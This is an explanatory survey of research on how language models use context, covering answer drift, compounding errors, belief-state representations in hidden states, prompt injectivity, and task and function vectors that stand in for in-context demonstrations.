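In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on multiple-choice questions. The prompt told the model to answer the same question repeatedly, one answer per line, so each answer became part of the context for the next. In their main example, Llama's average answer distribution shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off.

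Falck and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, with most trouble on long runs. One likely reason is that their prompts already contained dozens of observations, so the first few generated values carried little weight, whereas Kim and colleagues started with no answers.

A distribution can be stable and still inaccurate. On the CommonsenseQA benchmark, Llama answered 78 per cent of questions correctly when asked once, but only 50 per cent when the researchers used its long runs of repeated answers. Putting independently sampled "seed" answers in the prompt before a run reduced the early drift and raised accuracy to 74 per cent with one seed and 78 per cent with five.

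Kim and colleagues argue that, averaged over seeds, this doesn't change where the runs settle. The argument would work if the seeds had the same distribution as the first answers in an unseeded run. But the seeds come from the ordinary prompt, without the instruction to keep answering, and the jump from 50 to 74 per cent suggests the two distributions are quite different.

They also fine-tuned both models to make early predictions match later ones. This reduced the drift further, although calibration did not always improve. Kim and colleagues point out that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian prediction but doesn't guarantee good probabilities. For example, a model that picks an answer at random and then repeats it forever satisfies the property.

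*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same idea to written reasoning. It measures whether a model's initial belief predicts how that belief will change. A Bayesian's initial belief shouldn't predict the direction of change, because it would already account for any predictable change.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In ordinary use, a model's output may contain mistakes, which then become part of the context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a deliberately simple task. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each five-letter word in a set. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

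Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had fewer than half of its runs still free of errors. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy per turn declined as the runs got longer, even though the researchers scored each turn relative to the previous total so that one mistake didn't make all later answers wrong.

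To separate the effect of errors from that of length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the error rate in the history rose, even for very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3. These models were almost perfect after an error-free history, so length alone barely affected their accuracy.

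Concept drift is a natural explanation. Suppose 1 per cent of transcripts are careless, with errors in 30 per cent of turns, and the rest are careful, with errors in 1 per cent of turns. The predicted error rate starts at 1.29 per cent. After one error, the probability that the transcript is careless rises to 23 per cent, and the predicted error rate rises to 7.7 per cent. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar when they compare the effect to in-context learning and describe a drift towards "a personality that makes errors".

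This explains the experiment with artificial histories fairly well, because the researchers chose the errors there, but it doesn't fully explain the decline in ordinary runs. In the careful-or-careless example, a correct turn lowers the predicted error rate from 1.29 to 1.21 per cent, and correct turns are far more common than errors. Averaged over all sampled runs, the error rate stays at 1.29 per cent, for the same reason that 0.82 stayed at 0.82. Bayesian updating would make some runs worse and others better, but it wouldn't lower average accuracy. Explaining the observed decline requires another factor, such as difficulty with long contexts or too strong a reaction to errors.

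The experiments also measured only accuracy, which doesn't show what the model inferred. Wrong totals contradict the dictionary, and a model might infer that the task follows a different rule rather than that the author is careless.

Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text in the most likely way, or that each turn may have been more independent because the context didn't include earlier reasoning. The models' reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers. In models that didn't reason this way, removing the history reduced the effect, but asking them to check their answers didn't eliminate it.

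### Hidden states that run without tokens

Some newer systems take several steps between tokens by feeding the network's hidden state, its vector of internal activations, back into the network. There is then no sampled token to update on, and errors can build up in the vector itself. Hong distinguishes three kinds of error for such systems:

- the log loss on the next token;
- the squared error in predicting the next hidden state from the true current one;
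- the squared error after H steps in which the system uses only its own predicted states.

In Hong's central example, the hidden state has two parts. The first completely determines the next-token distribution. The second has no effect on tokens and takes a random step each time, with an average squared size of ρ. The best guess for the second part is that it stays where it is. Next-token prediction can be perfect, but after H steps the average squared error in the second part is H × ρ.

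The example proves that a low token loss doesn't guarantee an accurate hidden state. It doesn't show that the output would get worse, because by assumption no token depends on the part that drifts. The drift would matter if that part stored something used in later computation, such as a passcode needed only later in the text.

Error can grow even when the system has learned well. After "aab", the posterior for concept A is 0.9, and the best forecast of that posterior at every later step is also 0.9. The actual posterior will move towards 0 or 1 as tokens arrive, so the forecast's squared error grows from 0.035 after one token towards 0.09. Hong gives a similar case in which each new state is 0.9 times the old one plus noise with a variance of 1. The best predictor has a squared error of 1 after one step, 4.29 after eight and 5.08 after sixteen, and the error never exceeds 5.26.

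Whether errors stay bounded depends on how much the update stretches the distance between two states. If it multiplies every distance by at most L, and each single step has a squared error of at most ρ, Hong proves that the squared error after H steps is at most

ρ × [(L^H − 1) / (L − 1)]²

The bound never exceeds ρ / (1 − L)² when L is below 1, grows exponentially when L is above 1, and equals H² × ρ when L is exactly 1. Hong calls the H² × ρ bound sharp, but the example given has an error of only H × ρ. An update that misses by the same amount in the same direction every time would reach the bound.

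Accurate predictions of hidden states don't guarantee accurate predictions of tokens either. If the hidden state is always the same vector, the system can predict it perfectly over any number of steps, but it can do no better on tokens than assign each one a probability equal to its overall frequency.

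## What the model's hidden states must retain, and what they do

A transformer computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the final hidden state at the last position. It multiplies that vector by a fixed set of output weights and turns the results into probabilities.

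### The minimum requirement

The whole prompt therefore affects the next-token prediction only through one vector. If the model predicts perfectly, that vector is a predictive sufficient statistic, because a fixed calculation turns it into the correct next-token distribution. This follows from the definition alone, so it holds for any text.

The requirement is also weak, because the next-token distribution alone would meet it. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang et al.) argues for a stronger requirement on exchangeable sequences, that a perfect predictor's vector must determine the whole posterior over the latent variable. This is true only if the vector predicts all future tokens rather than just the next one.

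The two-letter language with a fair coin added is a counterexample. The prompt "ab" and a prompt that repeats it ten times give the same next-token distribution but different posteriors.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give a reason to expect hidden states to keep such differences. A network that discards them will predict some later token badly, and training penalises that too. The argument is strict for a recurrent network such as an LSTM, which retains information about the past only in its running memory. A transformer can access the vectors for earlier tokens, so it could recompute the difference when needed. Shai and colleagues accept that the implication is less obvious for transformers and treat it as a hypothesis to test.

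### Three kinds of sequence

Zhang and colleagues identify three cases in which they can say exactly what a summary should contain:

| Process | What the summary should contain | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from one unknown distribution | The sufficient statistics of the draws, such as the mean and spread of normally distributed numbers | Normal, coin-flip and exponential data |
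| Latent states that change over time | The posterior over the state that produces the next token | A hidden Markov model with 4 states and 64 tokens |
| A list of possible hypotheses | The posterior over the hypotheses | Points from one of 784 rectangles |

Zhang and colleagues trained small three-layer transformers on each kind of data and then fitted probes to the hidden states. A probe is a second model trained to predict some quantity from a hidden state. They mostly used linear probes, which are too simple to do much calculation, so a good fit suggests that the quantity was already in the hidden state.

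With independent draws, the probes recovered the sufficient statistics closely. They also recovered the moments of the posterior, though a slightly more powerful probe recovered the higher moments better. The researchers then tested the transformers on data unlike the training data, centring the normal distributions on 5 instead of 1 and raising the average probability of a 1 in the coin flips from 0.2 to 0.8. The probes could still recover the statistics, which would be hard to explain if the networks had only learned to recognise typical training sequences. The researchers ran this test only on independent draws.

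For the hidden Markov model, they tried to read several related quantities from the vectors at two neighbouring positions. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Quantity | Vector at token n | Vector at token n+1 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior over state n+1, given tokens 1 to n | 90.8 | 66.6 |
| Posterior over state n+1, given tokens 1 to n+1 | 53.2 | 86.5 |
| State n+1 in the single most likely sequence of states | 59.8 | 80.8 |

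The low figures in the middle column are expected, because the vector at token n cannot reflect a token that has not arrived. In the top row, the posterior that the model needs at token n is easy to read at that token and much harder one token later, when the model no longer needs it. The 66.6 per cent figure varied a lot between training runs, but the drop suggests that the vector holds a current summary and no clear record of earlier ones.

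In the rectangle task, the probe identified the correct rectangle 87 per cent of the time after 20 points and 99.5 per cent after 50. For rectangles of uneven widths, accuracy was lower, at 66 and 88.5 per cent. The vector has only 128 dimensions and the posterior has 784 entries, but five numbers determine the posterior completely: the number of points, and the smallest and largest values of each of their two coordinates.

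The earlier memorisation test also used the transformers trained on normally distributed numbers. In that test, the tenth token could be recovered perfectly from the vector at its position, but the previous nine only noisily. Perfect recovery of the tenth is expected because the residual stream at each position starts as an encoding of that position's token, and later layers only add to it. Information about the other nine can reach the vector only through attention, and the task requires little more than their combined statistics.

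### Belief states

Shai and colleagues study the second of these cases, latent states that change over time, in more detail. A belief state is the posterior over a process's hidden states given the tokens so far. When a token arrives, the new probability of each state is proportional to a sum over all the previous states. Each term in the sum is the previous state's probability times the chance that it emits that token and moves to the new state. Dividing each sum by the total of all the sums makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

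One example is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. It has three hidden states, one for each place in the cycle, all equally likely at the start. After "01", the random bit must come next. After "10", the next token is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. Both belief states therefore give the next token an even chance of being 0 or 1. But the token after that is certain to be 0 after "01" and has a 25 per cent chance of being 0 after "10".

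When a process has three hidden states, a belief state is three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, the points that a reader can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from Mess3 and used linear regression to look for the triangle in its 64-dimensional final vectors. The regression recovered the fractal, including on prompts it had not been fitted to. When they shuffled the belief states among the prompts, the pattern collapsed to a point.

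The fractal doesn't show that the vector holds more than the minimum needed to predict the next token. In Mess3, the belief state and the next-token distribution determine each other, so a vector that encoded only the next-token distribution would give the same fractal. A process that generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise, is a better test because many of its 36 belief states give identical next-token predictions.

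Here no single layer, including the final one, represented the belief states well. But when Shai and colleagues joined the vectors from all the layers, a linear map recovered the states. Distances between the recovered states closely matched distances between the true belief states (R², the share of variation explained, was 0.95), and matched differences in next-token predictions much less well (0.31). Joining the layers makes a good fit easier because the regression has more numbers to use. Still, the network apparently kept distinctions that mattered only for later tokens, and lost them before the final layer, where they weren't needed to predict the next token.

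Text presumably has many latent variables at once, and a joint posterior over all of them could be enormous. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five independent processes. Tracking the processes jointly would take 242 dimensions, whereas tracking each one separately takes 10, and the trained transformers ended up using about 10. Separate tracking loses information if the processes remain dependent once the tokens are known. Even then, the networks learned the smaller, lossy representation first and gradually added dimensions as training continued.

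### Belief states in language models

These transformers were trained only on the process in question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six existing open language models, with between about 2 and 9 billion parameters, prompts of 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov models. The researchers had designed 30 of the 40 processes themselves, so a model had to infer from the prompt both how the process worked and its current state.

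Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. These values are less impressive than they seem, because probes also did surprisingly well on most of the processes when the letters were independent random draws, with no hidden states to track. Evidently, a vector that records the last few letters can approximate the belief state well. Probes usually did better on real sequences than on random ones, and the advantage tended to be larger for processes where theory predicted a larger one. For two of the four families of processes, the vectors also contained information about the belief state that the next-token distribution could not explain.

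Qwen3.5-9B's actual predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that knows the process but sees only the last three to five letters. In most cases, predictions read out of the intermediate vectors were better than the model's output, so a hidden state can contain useful information that the model fails to use.

To check whether the models used the belief states, Balcells and colleagues altered the vectors at the last ten positions to encode a different belief state. The predictions moved towards those the new state implied, especially for changes in the last third of the layers. Inserting an unrelated belief state did not have this effect. But changing a belief state usually also changes the next-token distribution it implies, and the researchers acknowledge that this change in distribution could account for the result.

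Strings of letters are very different from English, and *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats whether similar structures exist for variables such as syntactic role as an open question. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) came closer to English by adding a known variable to ordinary-looking prose. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the text and compared its hidden states with the correct posterior over the eight directions.

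The best layer reached an R² of 0.49. A similar transformer, trained on text in which the directions changed in no particular order, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising how text written under each direction looks, and little from learning how the directions followed one another. A probe identified the active direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer that knew the writing model's exact probabilities. Each token carried only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the active direction, which may be why the model tracked it only partly.

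### Linear maps of log posteriors

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the latent variable in advance. *I Predict Therefore I Am* tries to show what next-token prediction does to a representation when nobody has identified the concepts. It starts from the assumption that the prompt x and the next token y are related only through concepts c:

P(x, y) = Σ P(x | c) × P(y | c) × P(c)

This is the strongest form of concept sufficiency, applied to one token. The theorem assumes it, so the theorem can't be evidence for it.

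The proof begins with the output layer. Let f(x) be the final vector for the prompt, and g(y) the output weights for token y. The log odds between two tokens are then

log [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))

Each pair of tokens gives one linear equation for the final vector, f(x). If f(x) has 4,096 numbers, 4,096 independent equations determine it. The diversity condition is that the vocabulary contains enough tokens with sufficiently different weights to provide these equations. Randomly initialised weights meet this condition with probability 1. The final vector is therefore a linear function of the log probabilities of the next token, regardless of how the text was produced.

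Concepts enter through Bayes' rule. For every concept c,

log P(y | x) = log P(c | x) + log P(y | c) − log P(c | x, y)

Without the independence assumption, the middle term would be log P(y | c, x), which can change with every prompt. With it, averaging over the concepts associated with each token and solving the linear equations gives

f(x) = A × (log posteriors of the concepts given x) + b − remainder

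Here A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The remainder comes from the last term in Bayes' rule, and the representation is a linear map of the log posteriors only if the remainder is negligible.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, make the same independence assumption and add that the context must nearly determine the concepts, meaning that the entropy of the concepts given the context is close to zero. They describe this as a relaxation of the common assumption in related work that the context determines the concepts exactly. It is still a strong assumption about language, as the unfinished sentence "The meeting is on" shows. The passcode prompt does determine its code, but in that case the independence assumption holds only if every code has its own concept.

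Both theorems also require that the posterior over concepts barely depend on which of the tokens in the linear equations comes next. By assumption, a prompt can affect the next token only through the concepts, so if two tokens are almost equally associated with every concept, no prompt can change their relative probabilities much. The log odds of these tokens determine f(x), so if the tokens met this requirement perfectly, f(x) would be the same for every prompt.

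The two-letter language with concepts A and B illustrates the problem. It satisfies the independence assumption exactly, and the representation can be a single number, the log odds of "a" against "b". Without the remainder, the theorem's formula gives 0.8 times the log posterior odds:

| Prompt | Log posterior odds, A to B | Correct representation | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
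| a | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| aa | 4.39 | 2.09 | 3.52 |
| aaa | 6.59 | 2.19 | 5.27 |

The formula becomes less accurate as the prompt determines the concept more clearly. The log posterior odds keep growing, but the correct value levels off at 2.20 because "b" has a probability of 0.1 even when A is certain. The condition on tokens rules this example out, since the two letters point to different concepts. If the concepts instead gave "a" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the letters would nearly meet the condition. But at log posterior odds of 8, the formula would give 0.16 and the correct value would be 0.04, so the error would be small in absolute terms but three times the correct value.

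The evidence from real models is indirect. *I Predict Therefore I Am* examines 27 binary concepts in several families of models, using pairs of texts that differ in one concept. For each concept, the difference between the paired representations aligns with the weights of a linear classifier for that concept, and much less with the weights for other concepts. The researchers fitted the classifiers to the same pairs, so some alignment was expected. The result supports the idea that models encode concepts linearly, but it doesn't test whether the prompt becomes redundant once the concepts are known.

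Even if the linear formula were accurate, it might not be possible to recover the posteriors from the vector. Liu and colleagues note that many different sets of log posteriors can produce the same representation, especially when there are more concepts than dimensions. They choose among these sets by favoring those in which only a few concepts are active.

### Every prompt has its own vector

A summary normally gives some different prompts the same value, as when "aab" and "aba" both have d = 1 in the two-letter language. But Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability 1, a transformer produces different final vectors for any two different prompts.

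For a given pair of prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the model's weights. If the activation functions are smooth enough, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of zero volume, like a curve on a plane. They construct weights for which the distance is not zero, so the second case must hold. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of being in that set, and they prove that gradient descent does not move the weights into it. Because there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all pairs of them at once.

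The researchers also looked for collisions in real models and found none among about 5 billion pairs of prompts. They counted two vectors as a collision only if they were less than one millionth apart. The two closest vectors in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart.

The theorem treats the vectors as exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts exceeds this at a length of about 4,200 tokens, so some prompts must share a vector. Many current models accept far longer prompts. Finding two prompts that share a vector may be practically impossible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee distinct vectors for prompts this long on real hardware.

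Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers a prompt from hidden states. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, in 28 seconds on average. It starts at the first position, tries candidate tokens until one produces the observed vector, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. The algorithm needs the vectors at all positions and only has to recover one more token from each. This fits Zhang and colleagues' memorisation test. Recovering a whole prompt efficiently from the final vector alone remains an open problem.

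### Keeping the prompt without using it

Under the diversity condition, the injectivity theorem rules out exact concept sufficiency for a trained transformer's own predictions. Two different prompts produce different final vectors, and any change in the final vector changes the log odds of at least one pair of tokens. The prompts therefore get different next-token distributions, so a summary that is the same for both prompts cannot reproduce both distributions exactly.

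But the difference can be tiny. Suppose a model gives another "a" a probability of 0.8200001 after "aab" and 0.8199999 after "aba". Perfect measurements would distinguish the prompts, but replacing both probabilities with 0.82 would cause only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ nats of excess log loss, the extra prediction loss from using a summary. A summary can therefore be sufficient in practice even though the hidden state identifies the exact prompt.

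The distance between two vectors also doesn't determine how much their difference affects the prediction. The output weights respond strongly to some directions and weakly to others, so two vectors that are far apart can give almost the same prediction if they differ mainly in directions that have little effect. We therefore can't tell from the absence of collisions or the success of a probe how much of the stored information affects the next token.

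Some of that information may affect later tokens instead. In the staff notes with the passcode, the digits do not help a model predict the page about deliveries, so the vectors on that page need not contain them in any accessible form. The digits remain in the vectors at their own positions, and the model can retrieve them through attention when the notes return to the north door. A transformer's memory of a prompt consists of all these vectors and grows with every token, so a single vector can be a compact summary while the details remain available in others.

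## Replacing the prompt with learned tokens or a single vector

If demonstrations matter only because they indicate a concept, we should be able to delete them, put something much smaller in their place and get the same predictions. In the sentiment prompt, the model would then see "Can't wait to see the second movie!" together with a stand-in for the concept "label film reviews". The stand-in works perfectly if

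P(y | stand-in, x) = P(y | demonstrations, x)

for every test input x and every answer y. Researchers have tried this with artificial tokens that they train for each task, and with vectors that they copy from a network's own hidden states.

Most of them measure accuracy, which is an easier test to pass than the equation. Suppose a model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.90 and "Negative" 0.10 with the demonstrations, but 0.55 and 0.45 with a stand-in. The top answer is the same, so an accuracy test would find no difference. But the KL divergence between the two predictions is 0.29 nats, about ten times the error from treating concept A as certain after "aab". A model can also do a task better with a stand-in than with the demonstrations. The stand-in is then more useful than the prompt, but it doesn't closely match the prompt's predictions.

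If learned tokens or a single vector can successfully replace the prompt, a summary of that size is enough for the task. A failed replacement is weaker evidence that the summary is too small, because another summary of the same size might have worked, or the network may be unable to use a summary inserted at that point.

### Concept tokens

Wang and colleagues' first algorithm adds ten new tokens to a model's vocabulary for each task. The model represents every token by an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The algorithm gives the new tokens random embeddings, places the tokens next to an input such as a film review, and gradually adjusts the embeddings to make the correct label more probable. It does not change the model's other weights. Lester and colleagues introduced this method, called prompt tuning, in 2021.

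For sentiment, topic and emotion, the algorithm works in the opposite direction, making the text more probable given the label. Wang and colleagues reason that reviewers form an opinion before they write, so the label is a cause of the text. In practice, they chose the direction for each task by testing which gave higher accuracy with random demonstrations.

They also prove that the tokens lead to the same predictions as the true concept when the training loss reaches its minimum. This holds only if some setting of the ten embeddings lets the frozen model reach the best possible loss, which isn't guaranteed.

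The tokens also don't summarize a prompt, because they are trained on a large set of labelled examples, whereas the prompts in these experiments contain four. Ten tokens in GPT2-large, the model that Wang and colleagues mainly used, amount to 12,800 adjustable numbers, so they are less compact than they sound. Even if the tokens worked perfectly, they would show only that a short input can make the model do the task. The model might still process real demonstrations in some other way.

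### Choosing demonstrations with the tokens

The second algorithm uses the trained tokens to choose real demonstrations. It takes 100 random labelled examples and, for each one, calculates the probability the model assigns to the task's concept tokens as a continuation, relative to the tokens of other tasks. This ratio estimates P(θ | example). The four examples with the highest estimates become the demonstrations, which are then used without the concept tokens.

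Scoring the examples separately can miss the best combination. Suppose three tasks are equally likely beforehand. Examples 1 and 2 each give the right task a posterior probability of 0.60 and the same wrong task 0.40. Example 3 gives the right task 0.55 and the other wrong task 0.45. The algorithm would choose examples 1 and 2, which together raise the right task to only 0.69. Examples 1 and 3 would have ruled out both wrong tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some examples work better together, but searching all the combinations would take too much computation.

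They tested the method on eight text classification datasets, with eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Accuracy was on average 12.5 per cent higher in relative terms than with random demonstrations, so an accuracy of 60 per cent would rise to 67.5 per cent. They used GPT2-large to choose the demonstrations for all the models. The same demonstrations also improved accuracy for GPT-J, OPT and LLaMA, which come from other developers.

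As a control, the researchers replaced the trained tokens with random words from the ordinary vocabulary. Demonstrations chosen with these words were no better than randomly chosen ones, so the gain depends on training the tokens. Using five tokens per task brought no improvement, and using twenty did worse than using ten.

This is good evidence that some examples indicate a task better than others, and that these are largely the same examples for different models. It is weak evidence for concept sufficiency, because the chosen demonstrations stay in the prompt and the model can use every word of them. The chosen examples also differed from random ones in that the film reviews were longer and more complex, and the labels were usually balanced across the datasets. Both differences could help a model that compares the test input with each demonstration without inferring a concept.

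### Mathematics problems

Wang and colleagues also tried the method on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems with written-out solutions. One of their comparisons was with demonstrations chosen for their similarity to each test question. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Demonstrations | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.4 | 17.0 | 50.2 | 76.5 |
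| Similar to the question | 13.1 | 18.3 | 53.5 | 78.1 |
| Chosen with Llama 2 7B | 19.3 | 21.6 | 54.3 | 81.2 |
| Chosen with GPT2-XL | 15.9 | 20.5 | 52.9 | 80.4 |

The test used 200 questions, so a single run at 50 per cent accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and some of these differences could easily be noise. For the 70B model, the demonstrations chosen with GPT2-XL did slightly worse than those chosen for similarity, although the paper describes its method as significantly better than both alternatives.

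The most important test of sufficiency is how well the concept tokens do without any demonstrations. The same table gives 15.2 per cent for Llama 2 7B and 7.3 per cent for GPT2-XL, but the paper's text puts prompt tuning with ten tokens at "less than 4%". The table's figures would mean that Llama 2 7B did better with the tokens alone than with four random demonstrations, though not as well as with four chosen ones. But if the text is right, the tokens fell far short of replacing the demonstrations.

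### Task vectors

Hendel and colleagues take their stand-in from the model itself. Their prompts look like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", and the model should answer "Yellow". They argue that the early layers work out the rule and store it in the hidden state at the last arrow, and that the later layers apply the rule to the last word. They test this in two steps:

1. **Extraction:** They run the model on the demonstrations followed by an irrelevant query, such as "Plum →", and save the hidden state at the last arrow after layer L. This is the task vector. Since the model hasn't seen the real query, the vector can't contain the answer to it.
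2. **Insertion:** They run the model on "Corn →" alone. At layer L, they overwrite the arrow's hidden state with the task vector and let the remaining layers continue as usual.

The researchers picked the best layer L for each model on separate data. They tested seven open models with between 2.8 and 30 billion parameters on 18 tasks with one-token answers. The task vector generally kept 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that the models had with demonstrations. These are some of the results for LLaMA 13B, in per cent:

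| Task | Query alone | Query and task vector | Query and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present tense to past tense | 1 | 100 | 98 |
| Country to capital | 17 | 84 | 86 |
| Last item in a list | 7 | 70 | 92 |
| French to English | 25 | 54 | 72 |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 5 | 34 | 50 |
| Average of all 18 tasks | 15 | 79 | 87 |

On average, the vector therefore provides about 90 per cent of the improvement that the demonstrations provide. This tests sufficiency much more directly than choosing better demonstrations does, because the model answers without the demonstrations.

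Hendel and colleagues didn't compare the full next-token distributions, but their accuracy figures show that some predictions changed. When Pythia 12B had to name the next letter of the alphabet, it was right 96 per cent of the time with the vector and 76 per cent with demonstrations, so the answers must have differed on at least 20 per cent of the queries. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the answers agreed. GPT-J named people's native languages with 82 per cent accuracy both ways, but its answers could still have differed on up to 36 per cent of the queries.

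In another experiment, the researchers left the demonstrations in place but inserted the vector for a different task. When the demonstrations showed how to name the next letter and the vector was for capitalising, the model capitalised correctly 77 per cent of the time. When the demonstrations showed the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, it produced the right "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time. The vector evidently influences the later layers more than the demonstrations do.

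A hidden state with thousands of numbers could record a lot about individual demonstrations as well as the task. To check, Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors for every task, each from different demonstrations and a different irrelevant query. The vectors for one task were closer to each other than to those for other tasks, so the choice of demonstrations had a fairly small effect. But each task follows a single simple rule. If the demonstrations paired twenty doors with random passcodes, the vector would have to store all twenty codes, and these experiments don't show whether it could.

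### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry a task. Attention heads are the units that move information between positions in a transformer, and GPT-J has 448 of them. The researchers recorded each head's average output over many prompts for a task, which removed the details of individual prompts. They then gave the model prompts with shuffled labels, which no longer demonstrate the task, replaced one head's output with its recorded average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer increased.

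Only a few heads had much effect. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues kept the ten with the largest effect across all tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task. The researchers add this vector to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers.

The average results for six tasks, such as antonyms and English-to-French translation, were as follows, in per cent:

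| Model | Query alone | Query and vector | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The test included only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so a vector that fully replaced the demonstrations would score 100%. When the prompt contains only the query, the vector recovers a little over half of GPT-J's correct answers. It does much better when the prompt also contains shuffled examples. One likely reason is that these examples still show the format and the kind of answer required, so the vector doesn't have to supply them.

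The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. After a phrase such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", the antonym vector raised the rate at which GPT-J produced an antonym from less than 1 per cent to 68 per cent.

Todd and colleagues tested whether a function vector merely makes certain output words more likely. The vector for capitals, for instance, could simply raise the probability of "Paris", "London" and other capitals. They applied the model's output weights directly to each function vector to get a distribution over the vocabulary, then constructed a second vector with almost the same distribution. For the capitals task, the two distributions differed by a KL divergence of only 0.0019, but accuracy fell from 83 per cent with the original vector to 29 per cent with the second. The original must therefore contain something else that the later layers use. Accuracy fell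 much less for antonyms and French translation, so a list of likely words explains more of the effect on some tasks than on others.

Function vectors do badly on most tasks that combine two operations. When the task was to put the last verb in a list into the past tense, GPT-J was right 89 per cent of the time with ten demonstrations, but only 18 per cent with the function vector. For the plural of the last noun, its accuracy was 90 and 28 per cent. Sometimes a vector built by arithmetic works better. Adding the vectors for "copy the last item" and "capital of the first country", then subtracting the one for "copy the first item", should give "capital of the last country". This combination was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the task's own function vector and 32 per cent for demonstrations. Because it was so much more accurate than the demonstrations, the combination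 clearly doesn't reproduce what the model does with them.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) looks for heads that represent a concept in the same way across question formats, such as open-ended and multiple choice. These are mostly different from the heads that make up function vectors. The top 20 of each kind had almost no overlap, although both tend to lie in similar layers. Copying activations from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones still identified the same function vector heads.

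This result fits poorly with the idea that an abstract, format-free concept determines the answer, because the heads with the most abstract representation don't have the strongest effect. It fits better with Wang and colleagues' definition, in which the concept includes both the task and the format.

### One vector as one demonstration

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like a single demonstration, made by adding up the original demonstrations with different weights. They derive this from a simplified transformer with linear attention. To predict the output for a test input, one layer of this network compares the test input with the input of each demonstration, multiplies that demonstration's output by the strength of the match, and adds up the results:

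prediction ∝ Σ yᵢ × (xᵢ · x)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the vectors for the input and output of demonstration i, and the dot product measures how well xᵢ matches the test input x.

In the task of switching a letter's case, "a" becomes "A" and "A" becomes "a". The vector (1, 0) represents "a" and (0, 1) represents "A". With both demonstrations in the prompt, the predictions for both test inputs are correct. The input "a" matches only the first demonstration, so the prediction is (0, 1), or "A". The input "A" matches only the second, so the prediction is (1, 0), or "a".

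Merging the two demonstrations with equal weights gives an input of (½, ½) and an output of (½, ½). Either test input matches the merged input with a strength of ½, so the prediction is (¼, ¼) whether the answer should be upper or lower case. In general, a single demonstration can only produce multiples of one output vector, which makes the mapping rank one. Tasks that need several independent output directions have a higher rank.

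Dong and colleagues prove that no rank-one mapping can turn x into y and also y into x, unless y equals x or −x. They then tested Llama 7B on tasks that combine a rule with its reverse, using ten demonstrations. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Task | One direction: demonstrations | One direction: vector | Both directions: demonstrations | Both directions: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 100 | 91 | 100 | 55 |
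| Present tense and "-ing" form | 99 | 95 | 80 | 41 |
| Singular and plural | 88 | 78 | 76 | 51 |
| English and French | 83 | 84 | 54 | 35 |
| Present tense and past tense | 98 | 91 | 52 | 33 |

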